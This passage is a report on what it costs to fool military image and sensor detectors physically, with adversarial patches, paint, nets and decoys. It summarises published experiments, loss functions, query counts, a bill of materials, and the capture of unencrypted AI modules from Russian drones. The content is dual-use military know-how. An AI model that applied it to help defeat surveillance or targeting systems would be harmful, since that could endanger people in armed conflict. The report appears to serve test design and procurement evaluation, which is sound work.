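# The cost of physically deceiving military image and sensor classifiers with patches, camouflage and decoys

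## What it means to deceive a military classifier physically, and what the cost includes

Armed forces use trained software to find vehicles, aircraft and people in pictures from drones and satellites, in thermal video and in images built from radar echoes. The software is usually a detector, which locates objects in an image and labels them. Strictly, a classifier only labels, but people often use the word for both. Physical deception means causing the model to err by changing the scene in front of the sensor, without tampering with its data or software. An opponent can do this with a printed pattern, a coat of paint, a net or an inflatable tank.

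Physical deception is older than image classifiers. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais, and German analysts took aerial photographs of them as evidence of a coming invasion there. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard policy study, compares those analysts with a trained model. Both match shapes and markings against known examples, but the model has no wider knowledge to draw on. A pattern can fool the model without looking like anything to a person, and a designer can search for such a pattern by computer.

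### From pixels to alarms

A detector starts from a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each pixel. The width of ground that one pixel covers, called the ground sample distance, depends on the camera and its height. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a six-metre truck is 60 pixels long. The model runs the grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and blotches of colour, and later ones respond to combinations of these, such as the outline of a cab. The model then outputs candidate boxes, often thousands, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every label it can assign.

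An image classifier learns what a truck looks like from a large number of labelled images, not from a written description. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the right labels score high. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (2026) that training ties colours, patterns, textures and gradients to labels. A target that differs from the training images is "out of distribution", and it can score low even though any soldier would recognise it. Photographs from 2023 show Russian aircraft parked with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings.

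Most of the candidate boxes are worthless, so the software discards those that score below a threshold. Suppose the buyer sets it at 0.5. A truck in the open scores 0.82, the software merges the overlapping boxes around it into one, and the operator gets an alarm. With a net over the cargo bed, the same truck scores 0.44 and the operator gets no alarm. The net only has to lower the score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would restore the alarm for the truck, but it would also produce false alarms for farm sheds that score 0.42. A claim that a pattern "defeats" a detector therefore means little without the threshold used in the test. Unless someone has calibrated the scores, a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such alarms are right.

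A detector's boxes and labels can fail separately. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran three detectors on the footage. Even without any deception, one detector often labelled the Jeep a building, though it still drew a box around it in most frames. That error matters little to an analyst who checks every box, but a weapon that attacks only boxes labelled "vehicle" would pass over the Jeep.

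### Missed targets and false ones

A deceiver can try to cause a false negative, where the model misses a real target, or a false positive, where it reports a non-target. Hiding a missile launcher requires a false negative. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues use, people must confirm each detection, so a flood of false positives takes up their time until they stop trusting the software. The Belfer Center describes the same tactic against a security camera, which the owner switches off after enough false alarms.

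Missed vehicles and false alarms depend on the same detection threshold, which a force can exploit by using nets and decoys together. Lowering the threshold to detect trucks under nets also causes less convincing decoys to trigger alarms.

Conventional camouflage is meant to make a target go unnoticed. It uses nets, paint and other materials to blend an object into its background or obscure its outline. It is not designed against a particular model, and it can work on both people and software. It does not always aim to hide the object completely. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010), a manual for company-level leaders, notes that preventing identification is often enough to improve survival.

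An adversarial patch is also meant to make a classifier miss or mislabel the target, but its designer optimises it against a model. The designer pastes a trial pattern onto images of the target, runs the model, calculates which colour changes would lower the target's score, makes them, and repeats until the score stops falling. Someone then prints or paints the pattern. Covering part of a truck with anything may lower its score, so a fair test also needs a control patch, a random or unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place.

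Dazzle paint, the bold stripes or swirls that appeared on Russian trucks in Ukraine in 2026, makes a vehicle look unlike the images a classifier was trained on, but does not hide it from people. The painters want the classifier to miss the vehicle or mislabel it, and they can achieve either without computing anything.

Decoys are meant to cause false positives. The US Army text *Employment Of Decoys* describes a decoy as generally an imitation of something on the battlefield, used to draw attention away from a more important area. Even a flat imitation that the enemy recognizes as fake in photographs has some value, because the enemy used a reconnaissance flight to find that out.

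A pattern that hides a vehicle in one image may still fail to hide it throughout an overflight. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern succeeds in 99% of frames in a video at 30 frames per second, the detector still finds the vehicle in 0.3 frames per second, or once every 3.3 seconds, which they judge sufficient for tracking software to follow it. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which makes the detector look more effective. The same pattern in the same light is likely to produce the same error in many consecutive frames, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer. Trials therefore need to count success over whole passes as well as in individual frames.

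### Why the deceiver works on the scene

Much of the early research altered images directly, changing every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. To do this to a military drone, an opponent would have to get into the network and change the data between the sensor and the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access could also launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that, given such access, ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically optimised inputs. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

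Where that defence holds, the opponent can still choose what to put in front of the sensor. An opponent who separately obtains a copy of the model, for example from a crashed drone or a contractor's laptop, can design patterns against it at leisure but must still apply them as paint or vinyl.

Deceiving a classifier with a physical pattern is harder than deceiving it with an altered digital image. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list the distortions that a physical pattern has to survive, including changes in viewing distance, angle and lighting, and the limits of the camera, none of which the deceiver controls. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which gains on digital images fell sharply in physical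 settings. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs *SABER*, a project to build a team that attacks military AI for test purposes. Its programme description states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the risks remain largely unknown.

### What the deceiver pays for

Attack cost is everything the deceiver must spend to achieve a stated effect, such as making a detector miss a truck on nine out of ten passes from 300 metres. It has five parts.

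| Part of the cost | What belongs in it | When the deceiver pays |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Computing, skilled labour, training images, prototypes | Once per pattern, and again if the defender's retraining defeats it |
| Unit cost | Printing, paint, net or inflatable | For every vehicle or decoy |
| Deployment | Crew time, transport, training, upkeep | At every move, and as materials wear |
| Knowledge of the model | Espionage, captured equipment, or research to build a stand-in | Up front, and again when the model changes |
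| Access for testing | A working copy or query fees, plus a camera, an aircraft and a range | For every round of trials |

Published prices tend to cover only the unit cost. The Belfer Center puts $1.50 on the tape that would make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but that figure excludes the labour of working out where to put the tape and the trials that confirm the placement. *ColorFD* (2026) tested patches made from sheets of coloured paper, in a palette of 75 colours, against YOLOv5u, one of a widely used family of detectors. These materials are very cheap, and the expense lies in the search for the right colours, which needs repeated queries to a detector. The physical trial took place in a controlled imaging setup, so it doesn't show what a patch that works in the field would cost.

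*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), a game-theoretical analysis, separates costs that arise before any attack from those that continue while it runs. An attacker spends time studying the options, gathering information about the target and building a prototype even if no attack follows. Running the attack adds computing costs and any fee per query. The distinction matters at scale because a force can spread the cost of one design over a thousand trucks but still has to buy a net for each truck.

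Laboratory papers leave out deployment, which may be the largest part of the cost for nets. The U.S. Army manual tells commanders to consider how long a unit will stay in one place, how long it has to put camouflage up, and how long it needs to take everything down and re-erect it after a move. A change of terrain or mission often requires more training. A net that costs little per year of service can still take too much time to handle for a unit that moves every few hours.

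A deceiver can know how a detector works without having access to it, and vice versa. An engineer may learn from a conference talk which type of network a detector uses but have no copy to test a pattern on. The pattern can then be tested only on the battlefield, where results come slowly and failures mean lost trucks. Even then, nobody can be sure whether the pattern failed or a human operator spotted the vehicle.

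The cost includes more than money, because a disguise that fools a classifier can make a vehicle easier for people to notice. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* notes that effective patches are often conspicuous, and Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a human can easily detect dazzle paint. On radar, small metal reflectors can swamp a vehicle's echo, but Zhang and colleagues warn that the bright spots draw attention and may prompt the defender to send a camera. If a pattern saves ten trucks from the software but gives away three to human observers, the net saving is seven trucks.

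The U.S. Army manual lists two more risks. Camouflage can stop friendly troops from recognising a unit, and they may then fire on it. An enemy who sees through a poor decoy will also search harder nearby, since decoys usually stand close to the real thing, so a poor decoy may not be worth having even if it wastes the enemy's time. A failed attempt may also teach the defender something about the attacker's methods. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* counts this loss as a negative reward.

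### A success rate without a price

In an invented case, a buyer is choosing between two detectors, and a test team reports that its best printed pattern hid trucks from each of them 90% of the time. By that figure, the detectors are equal. The team then tapes a plain sheet of paper to the truck. Detector A still misses the truck 90% of the time, but Detector B finds it almost every time. The team needed a pattern computed from B's model to fool B, and an opponent would have to steal that model.

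Let *F* be the costs the deceiver pays once, *u* the cost per truck, *n* the number of trucks and *s* the success rate. The cost per hidden truck is then

(*F* + *n* × *u*) / (*n* × *s*).

These examples assume that the deception hides 90% of the trucks from either detector. If the fixed cost *F* is zero for Detector A, and paper, tape and a few minutes' work cost $10 a truck, each hidden truck costs about $11, however many there are. If deceiving Detector B takes $2 million for the theft, $50,000 for the design and $300 a truck for printed vinyl, each hidden truck costs about $23,000 with 100 trucks and about $560 with 10,000, which is still some fifty times the cost for A.

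Attackers respond to such differences in cost. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Phishing differs from hiding trucks, but a military opponent has the same reason to try cheap methods first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cheaper, non-adversarial methods often suffice, and they advise the Pentagon to estimate what an adversary's actions would cost.

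A buyer does not know the enemy's prices, but *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022), which deals with models that read tables of records, argues that the defender needs only a lower bound. A system that withstands every attack an opponent could afford at the lower-bound costs will also withstand an opponent with the same budget and higher real costs. For espionage, though, the lower bound is close to guesswork, and it can become wrong overnight. If someone leaks the model for Detector B, the $2 million drops out of *F*, and the price of hiding each of 100 trucks falls from about $23,000 to about $890. A buyer who has only the total cannot redo this calculation, so the test report has to list each part of the cost separately.

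## What the attacker knows about the target model and how that changes the cost

In the example of the two detectors, stealing the model accounted for most of the cost of deceiving Detector B. A real opponent may not have to pay that much, depending on how much it must know about the model to design a working pattern and how well the defender guards that information. Any test team, including DARPA's SABER, has to decide how much its mock attacker may know before it designs any patterns.

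Researchers distinguish white-box attacks, where the designer has the model's parameters, from black-box attacks, where the designer cannot see inside the model. Some papers use "black-box" for an attacker who has had no contact with the model, and others for one who can run thousands of images through it and read the scores. These two attackers face very different costs, so a test report needs finer categories of access.

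| What the attacker has | How it helps the design | What a real opponent must do to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | Copy a published pattern, or compute one on any public detector | Almost nothing: some skilled labour and a graphics card |
| Model family | Build a stand-in of the same design | Read tenders, talks and job advertisements; the exact version may take espionage |
| Training data | Train a stand-in on the same images | Download them if they are public; otherwise steal them, or fly and label a substitute set |
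| Score-only queries | Improve a pattern by trial and error on the model itself | Pay a small fee for a web service; obtain a working unit or copy of a weapon's model |
| Full parameters | Calculate which colour changes lower the score | Break into a network, recruit an insider or read captured hardware |

A surrogate model stands in for the target model, and a pattern transfers if it also works on the real target. Computing is a minor expense, and *ColorFD*'s experiments ran on one gaming graphics card. Images cost more. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker who knows less about the model has to spend more on finding, labelling and sorting training data.

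### RAND's experiment with five levels of knowledge

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as ships, trucks and frogs, and trained a small neural network that labelled 73% of them correctly. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction in one step. For each level of knowledge, they calculated these changes using the model an attacker would have, then tested the altered images on the defender's network.

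An attacker who had the defender's parameters cut the network's accuracy by 65 percentage points, to 8%. An attacker who had the training data and the architecture (the number and arrangement of the layers) but not the parameters trained a surrogate model and cut accuracy by 63 points. The drop was 57 points with the training data but the wrong architecture (32 hidden layers instead of 64), and 58 points with the right architecture but home-made data. An attacker with neither the training data nor the right architecture still cut accuracy by 55 points, to 18%. Blurring this last attacker's training images, to imitate a different camera or resolution, weakened the attack by only 2 points.

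An attacker who knew nothing about the model did ten points worse than one who knew everything, but still made the network misclassify four pictures out of five. Knowing only the training data added two points to the black-box result, knowing only the architecture added three, and knowing both added eight. Knowing the parameters as well added only two more. Each level has a single figure, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but at face value an opponent who already holds the training data gains little by stealing the model as well.

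The ten-point gap is not a reliable estimate for a truck in a field. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and shows one object, which the network has to label but not locate. The attack is also one of the simplest. Methods that take many small steps usually drive an unprotected network's accuracy close to zero when they have its parameters, so a better attack would probably have widened the gap between attackers who know the model and those who don't. The attacker also altered every pixel digitally, including the background. The same team designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors. Digital versions cut detection nearly to zero, but printed patches on a real Jeep had no effect once the drone flew above about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues caution that results will vary from case to case and recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its production models.

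### When a pattern works on only one detector

Quaranta (2025), in the Politecnico di Torino master's thesis *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, found that not knowing the target model put the attacker at a much larger disadvantage. Quaranta trained versions 5, 8 and 10 of the public YOLO detector further on drone images, then tried to hide flying drones from them.

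The first trial was about as cheap as an attack can be. Quaranta copied ten patches from published papers as image files and pasted them onto the drones. The most damaging patch lowered mean average precision, a standard score for how accurately a detector finds and labels objects, by 2 to 23 points depending on the model, and by less than 10 points for most models. This weakness is partly due to the patches' original purpose, not just the unknown model. They were not designed to hide drones against the sky, and several were meant to hide people from surveillance cameras.

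Quaranta then optimised new patterns with full access to each detector and tried them on the other two. The table shows the loss in recall (the share of real drones that a detector finds) in percentage points. Without any pattern, recall was 96% for YOLOv5 and 91% for the other two.

| Pattern | Loss on YOLOv5 | Loss on YOLOv8 | Loss on YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single patch designed on YOLOv5 | 57 | 1 | 7 |
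| Single patch designed on YOLOv8 | 6 | 59 | 2 |
| Single patch designed on YOLOv10 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Single white patch (control) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Tiled pattern designed on YOLOv5 | 63 | 40 | 30 |
| Tiled pattern designed on YOLOv8 | 49 | 54 | 29 |
| Tiled pattern designed on YOLOv10 | 47 | 36 | 41 |
| Tiled random noise (control) | 34 | 23 | 17 |

The single patches barely transferred. In five of the six cases where a patch was tested on a detector it was not designed on, a plain white patch did more damage. All three detectors were trained on the same drone images, so the designer had roughly the same knowledge as the RAND attacker who had the data but the wrong architecture. That attacker still achieved 57 of a possible 65 points, but here a patch that took 57 points off YOLOv5 took only 1 off YOLOv8. These patches used blues and whites to suit the sky. In a green palette, the patch designed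 on YOLOv8 transferred much better, taking 37 points off YOLOv8 and 31 off YOLOv5.

Tiled patterns, which repeat a small design over the whole drone, appear far more effective, but much of their effect requires no knowledge of any model. The pattern designed on YOLOv5 lowered YOLOv8's score by 40 points, and random noise tiled in the same way lowered it by 23. Optimisation therefore contributed about 17 points on YOLOv8, compared with 29 on YOLOv5. Without the noise control, a tester would wrongly attribute the whole 40-point drop to the surrogate. Across all the pairings, optimisation contributed 12 to 17 points on detectors other than the one the pattern was designed for.

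These tests were digital and covered one kind of target, and they also don't give a general figure for how much effectiveness an attack loses when the attacker doesn't know the target model. In these tests, the loss ranged from ten points to nearly all of the effect, depending on the pattern and the pair of models. A buyer has to measure that loss on the detector under test.

### Why queries are cheap on a web service and expensive on a weapon

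An attacker who cannot see the model's parameters may still be able to query it. Each query submits one image and returns the boxes, labels and scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes an attack called PatchBandit that needs only these outputs. It starts with a small patch of random colours and picks a promising place for it on the image. It tries slightly altered versions, shifts the colours towards those that lower the score, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attempt counts as a success if the score of the image's top label falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below.

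By that standard, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN (an older, slower design) and 59.1% with YOLOS (which uses a transformer). The number of queries this took is less clear, because the paper gives the median for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in its main results and 49 elsewhere. An attacker can use fewer queries by accepting a more visible patch. A fixed large patch needed a median of 133 queries in the main results, but it covered about 15% of the image instead of 8% and succeeded less often.

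The paper contrasts its 49 queries with about 110,000 for an earlier score-only method. The comparison favours PatchBandit, because it computes a new patch for each image, while the earlier method produced one patch for use on many. A truck that a drone films from changing heights and angles needs a pattern that works in all of those views, so the larger figure is the better guide to how many queries an attacker would need. The only physical trial used a patch on bottles, photographed from 40 to 54 centimetres away. In two of the four reported conditions, YOLOv5 still detected a bottle but put the box in the wrong place.

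An attacker who can query the model enough times may lose little by not knowing its parameters. *ColorFD* places four plain coloured squares on each aircraft in an overhead image and improves their positions and colours over up to 100 rounds, testing a population of candidates in each. That probably means thousands of queries per image, and some aircraft needed several attempts. In a digital test, it hid 79.6% of the aircraft from YOLOv5u, compared with 77.6% and 59.0% for two white-box methods and 3% for random noise.

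Querying a web service 110,000 times costs $110 at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per image, and a computer can send the queries overnight. But a weapon in flight returns no scores, and the attacker has to wait for an enemy drone to pass for each battlefield trial. If ten drones pass each day, 1,079 queries take three and a half months and 110,000 take thirty years.

Each of those passes also gives the attacker less information than a query does. In PatchBandit, a drop in the score from, say, 0.82 to 0.80 shows that a colour change helped. If a drone attacks the truck both before and after the change, the attacker can't tell that it helped. The defender may also change the model in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks once the defender notices an attack, and that deploying the software update then takes hours.

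A test team has its own copy of the detector and can run 110,000 queries in an afternoon. If it does, it should report the number of queries and explain how an enemy could have made them.

### How secrecy fails

An opponent can sometimes get close to the target model without stealing anything, by downloading the public model it was built from. Builders commonly start from a public model and train it further on their own images, as both Quaranta and *ColorFD* did, and a military contractor short of labelled images has the same reason to do so. It is uncertain how much the public model would help an opponent. Quaranta designed each pattern on the further-trained detector, not the public original, so the thesis doesn't measure this. The poor transfer between YOLO versions suggests that an opponent needs to know more than the model family.

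An attacker who cannot find out which version of the model is in use can combine patches made for several versions. Quaranta combined three single patches into one mosaic, which lowered recall by 42, 35 and 34 points on the three detectors, compared with 34, 23 and 17 for tiled noise. Preparing three surrogate models instead of one takes some extra computing and labour, a trivial expense compared with using espionage to identify the version.

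An attacker who steals the model no longer has to guess how it behaves. A compact detector is a file of perhaps tens of megabytes, and there may be copies with the contractor, at the test range and on every drone. Zhang and colleagues examined a defence against theft that they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the rest in reserve. If the defender learns of a theft, they replace the fielded model with one the thief has never seen.

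A model trained on less data is weaker from the start. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a network trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy under the black-box attack, while networks trained on a third of it kept 10 to 12%. A single full network would fall to 8% after a theft. If the reserve networks stay at 10 to 12% before and after a theft, using them improves expected accuracy only when the chance of theft is above roughly 60 to 80%, and only if the defender notices the theft in time. Retraining the stolen network on the same data looks no better. The thief's copy would then be a surrogate with the right data and architecture, and an attack with that much knowledge still cut accuracy by 63 points. The team also tried shuffling the pixels of every image in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This weakened the attacks regardless of what the attacker knew, but it cut the model's own accuracy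 by 20%.

Drones give an attacker a route to the model that a guarded data centre doesn't, because they crash in enemy territory. Ukrainian specialists have repeatedly found AI computing modules in Russian weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence disclosed the components of the V2U, a strike drone that it says searches for and selects targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that they included a Chinese minicomputer built on Nvidia's Jetson Orin module. UNITED24 Media reported a Jetson computer in a downed Geran-2 attack drone. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) identified a Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome cruise missile and said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. By November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles*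 (2026) described the module as present in several types of strike weapon.

An attacker who recovers a module may not be able to read its contents. The best documented case of reading one followed an attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials said that the drone's Jetson Orin was not encrypted. Experts could view the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and they examined code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026) reports that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted.

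Neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions the trained parameters, or any attempt to run the model and design a pattern against it. Still, the parameters were very likely on board to be copied, because the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator and so had to recognise targets themselves. Builders often compile a model into a form that runs fast on one type of chip and is hard to take apart. In that case the captor might not be able to mount a white-box attack straight away, but could query the model without limit. At ten images a second, 110,000 queries take about three hours.

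The equipment for this is cheap. The Insider puts the price of a Jetson Orin at several hundred dollars and reports that Nvidia admits resellers offer it widely, so a captor who damages the original can buy another. One capture may also help against more than one weapon. TechRadar reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, linked the Molniya's equipment to the V2U, the only drone previously seen with the same setup. Shared hardware does not prove that the two drones run the same model, but a captor would check whether they do.

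Knowing which types of target a model recognises is useful even without its parameters. The Molniya's software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. A defender who knows that can cover the real tanks or set up false ones without needing an optimised pattern.

How much an acceptance test should let the attacker know about the model depends on where the model will be used. If a detector will fly on drones that the enemy can recover, the test should include an attacker with the full parameters, unless the supplier can show that a captor could neither read nor run the module. For a detector that processes satellite images in a guarded data centre, an attacker working from surrogate models is a more realistic starting point, and a test with the full parameters shows how much damage to expect if the model is stolen.

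## Adversarial patches: what they cost to make and from how far away they work

An attacker who has a detector's full parameters still has to make a paper or vinyl patch that fools it from the air. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt at this for military targets. The team came from TNO (the Dutch applied-research organisation), the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. Large aircraft are hard to cover quickly with a net, and a net may leave the outline recognisable, so the team wanted to know whether a small pattern on top of an aircraft would hide it from software that screens drone footage before a person looks at it.

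They worked entirely in simulation, pasting patches onto satellite and Google Earth images of parked aircraft. They used 2,200 images to design the patches and 850 to test them. They attacked YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector, with access to its parameters. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one gaming graphics card. The table gives the detector's average precision, which is 100% without a patch because the team treated the detector's findings on the clean images as correct.

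| Patch | With random noise (control) | With the optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large: a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small: a tenth of the width and height | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch lowered the score by 94 points, but plain noise of the same size lowered it by 48, so about half the effect came from covering the aircraft. The small patch lowered the score by 62 points, compared with 6 for noise of the same size. When the team shrank the large design to the small size, it beat noise by only 24 points, compared with 56 for the pattern designed at that size. The team didn't print any patches, but they expected printed ones to work about as well because other researchers had used printed patterns to hide people from cameras at ground level.

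### The loss function and what each term costs

The TNO team adapted their method from that work on hiding people, and later studies of vehicles use nearly the same one. The designer writes down a number, the loss, that is small when the patch is good, and a computer adjusts the patch to reduce it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used the following loss for a patch *P*, and Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, kept both the formula and the weights:

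*L*(*P*) = *S*(*P*) + 0.01 × *N*(*P*) + 2.5 × *V*(*P*).

*S* is the highest objectness score, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object of any kind, in the image with the patch in it. *N*, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each patch pixel's colour and the nearest colour a printer can reproduce. *V*, the total variation, is the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, which is larger for fine noise than for broad areas of one colour.

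At each step, the software pastes the patch onto the targets in a photograph at a slightly different size, angle, brightness and contrast. Du and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees in either direction. The TNO team, whose aircraft could face in any direction, rotated it through the full 360 degrees and got patterns with mostly circular symmetry.

A single patch that must work in many views is much weaker than one made for a single image. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this on computer-rendered vehicles seen from above, using a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they computed a separate patch for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded, even when limited to printable colours. A single patch for all vehicles and heights succeeded on 58% of the same images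 when it could use any colours, and on 42% when it had to have printable colours and a plausible design.

The printability term does not seem to weaken a patch much. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) compared a patch designed with the term to one designed without it, in digital tests on a person detector. The detector's average precision fell to 25% with the term and 45% without it, so the patch designed with it was stronger. The comparison used only one patch of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

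The usual list of printable colours is generic, but real printers differ. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, which came out 46% less vivid than specified. Designing with the measured colours made the attack stronger on three of six pixel-labelling models trained for the task and weaker on two of four detectors. The particular hues mattered more than how vivid they were. On one model, three random palettes of similar lightness and vividness gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. An attacker can measure a printer's colours for the price of printing and scanning a chart, but cannot tell beforehand whether designing with them will strengthen the attack.

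When the TNO team penalised colourfulness to make the small patch harder for people to spot, the patch lost much of its advantage over noise.

Moderate smoothness helps the attacker, but too much makes the patch less effective. Woo and Lee varied the weight on *V* for strips laid around a car. With no smoothness term, the strips reduced the average objectness score by 33%. The reduction was 81% at a weight of 1, 79% at the usual 2.5, and 47% at 40, where the strips were almost a single colour. Moderate weights probably help because the software blurs fine noise when it resizes an image for the detector.

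Imposing all the constraints at once can remove nearly all of a patch's effect. In a matched comparison by Shrestha and colleagues, an unconstrained 1.2-metre patch succeeded on 4.2% of vehicles. Success fell to 0.1% when the patch had limits on detail, smoothness and palette and had to resemble an ordinary cargo design.

### A poster on a car roof

Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University in South Korea, computed their patches on an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. They describe a printed A0 roof sheet, about 1189 by 841 mm, on coated paper of 160 grams per square metre, so the sheet weighs about 160 grams. They targeted YOLOv3, trained further on overhead photographs of cars, and assumed the attacker knew all its parameters.

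They also tried two layouts that leave the car untouched. One surrounds it on three sides with strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so a driver can park inside the pattern. The other has a strip on each side. Without any patch, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) in the digital tests was 56.2%.

| Layout | mAP with a random control | mAP with the optimised pattern | Share of the fall that the control alone produced |
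|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 20.0% | 6.0% | 72% |
| Strips on three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 59% |
| Strips on two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 37% |

Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised patterns. For the roof sheet, however, a random pattern produced about 70% of the optimised sheet's reduction in mAP, which suggests that covering the roof mattered more than optimising the pattern. The random pattern had a relatively smaller effect on objectness, cutting the score by 29%, compared with 73% for the optimised sheet. The mAP figures matter more to a buyer who cares about missed vehicles. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can get most of the mAP reduction with a sheet of random colours.

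Whether simulating weather during design helps also depends on the score used. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow does not help, because patches designed that way reduced objectness less in nearly every test. But those patches produced a lower mAP than patches designed without simulated weather in every layout, whether or not the test images included weather.

The field results in Woo and Lee's paper come from an earlier study by Du and colleagues, which their table cites. Both papers report 5,225 frames from a side street and 2,126 from a car park. Du and colleagues, at two Australian universities, filmed the street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and the car park from a drone at 60 metres. They measured the average objectness score with the patch as a fraction of the score without it.

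| Site and layout | Car and conditions | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof sheet | Grey and white cars, in sun and shade, parked and moving | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, strips on three sides | Grey car, parked in sun | 0.43 |
| Side street, strips on three sides | White car, parked in sun | 0.75 |
| Car park, roof sheet | Blue car, parked in shade | 0.21 |
| Car park, roof sheet | Grey car, parked in sun | 0.51 |
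| Car park, roof sheet | White car, parked in sun | 0.75 |

Woo and Lee's abstract gives the fraction of the car's normal detection score that remains as 0.197 to 0.343, but that range covers only the roof sheets in the side street. The full table runs up to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss a car that normally scores 0.9 if the fraction were 0.20, because the score would fall to 0.18. At 0.75 the car would still score 0.67, and the operator would get the alarm.

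The strips were the most effective layout in computer tests, as measured by objectness, but were less effective than the roof sheet in the street. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of view weaken the effect of a pattern on the ground, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Du and colleagues had the detector's parameters and designed each patch using 500 to 780 photographs of the test site, taken from the same height as in the test. They did not try a random sheet on a real car as a control. Their digital tests showed that such a control can produce much of the effect, so a buyer cannot tell from the field figures how much the computed pattern added to the effect of a bright poster.

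Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal under harder conditions, and it was much less effective. They applied the 2-metre decal to vehicles that hadn't been used to design it and viewed them from heights of 19 to 63 metres, at angles up to 70 degrees from the vertical. In simulation, the decal made four detectors miss 3% to 7% of the vehicles they had previously found, compared with 1% to 5% for an unoptimised decal of the same size. The team also stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from proportionally shorter distances. None of these attacks succeeded, but the trial was small enough that its result is consistent with a true success rate as high as 13%, so it doesn't rule out the 12% that the simulation had predicted.

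### A bill of materials

The next table lists the cost of making a patch like the one on the car roof. The equipment and quantities are based on Woo and Lee and on Du and colleagues. All the prices, including the price of four weeks of labour, are rough estimates in US dollars.

| Item | What the researchers used | Estimated price | When the attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet and fixings | One A0 colour print on coated paper | $35 | For every vehicle |
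| Graphics card | One RTX 4070 | $600 | Once |
| Photographs for the design | 500 to 780 images from the expected viewing height | $1,500 for a hired drone and pilot | For every new site |
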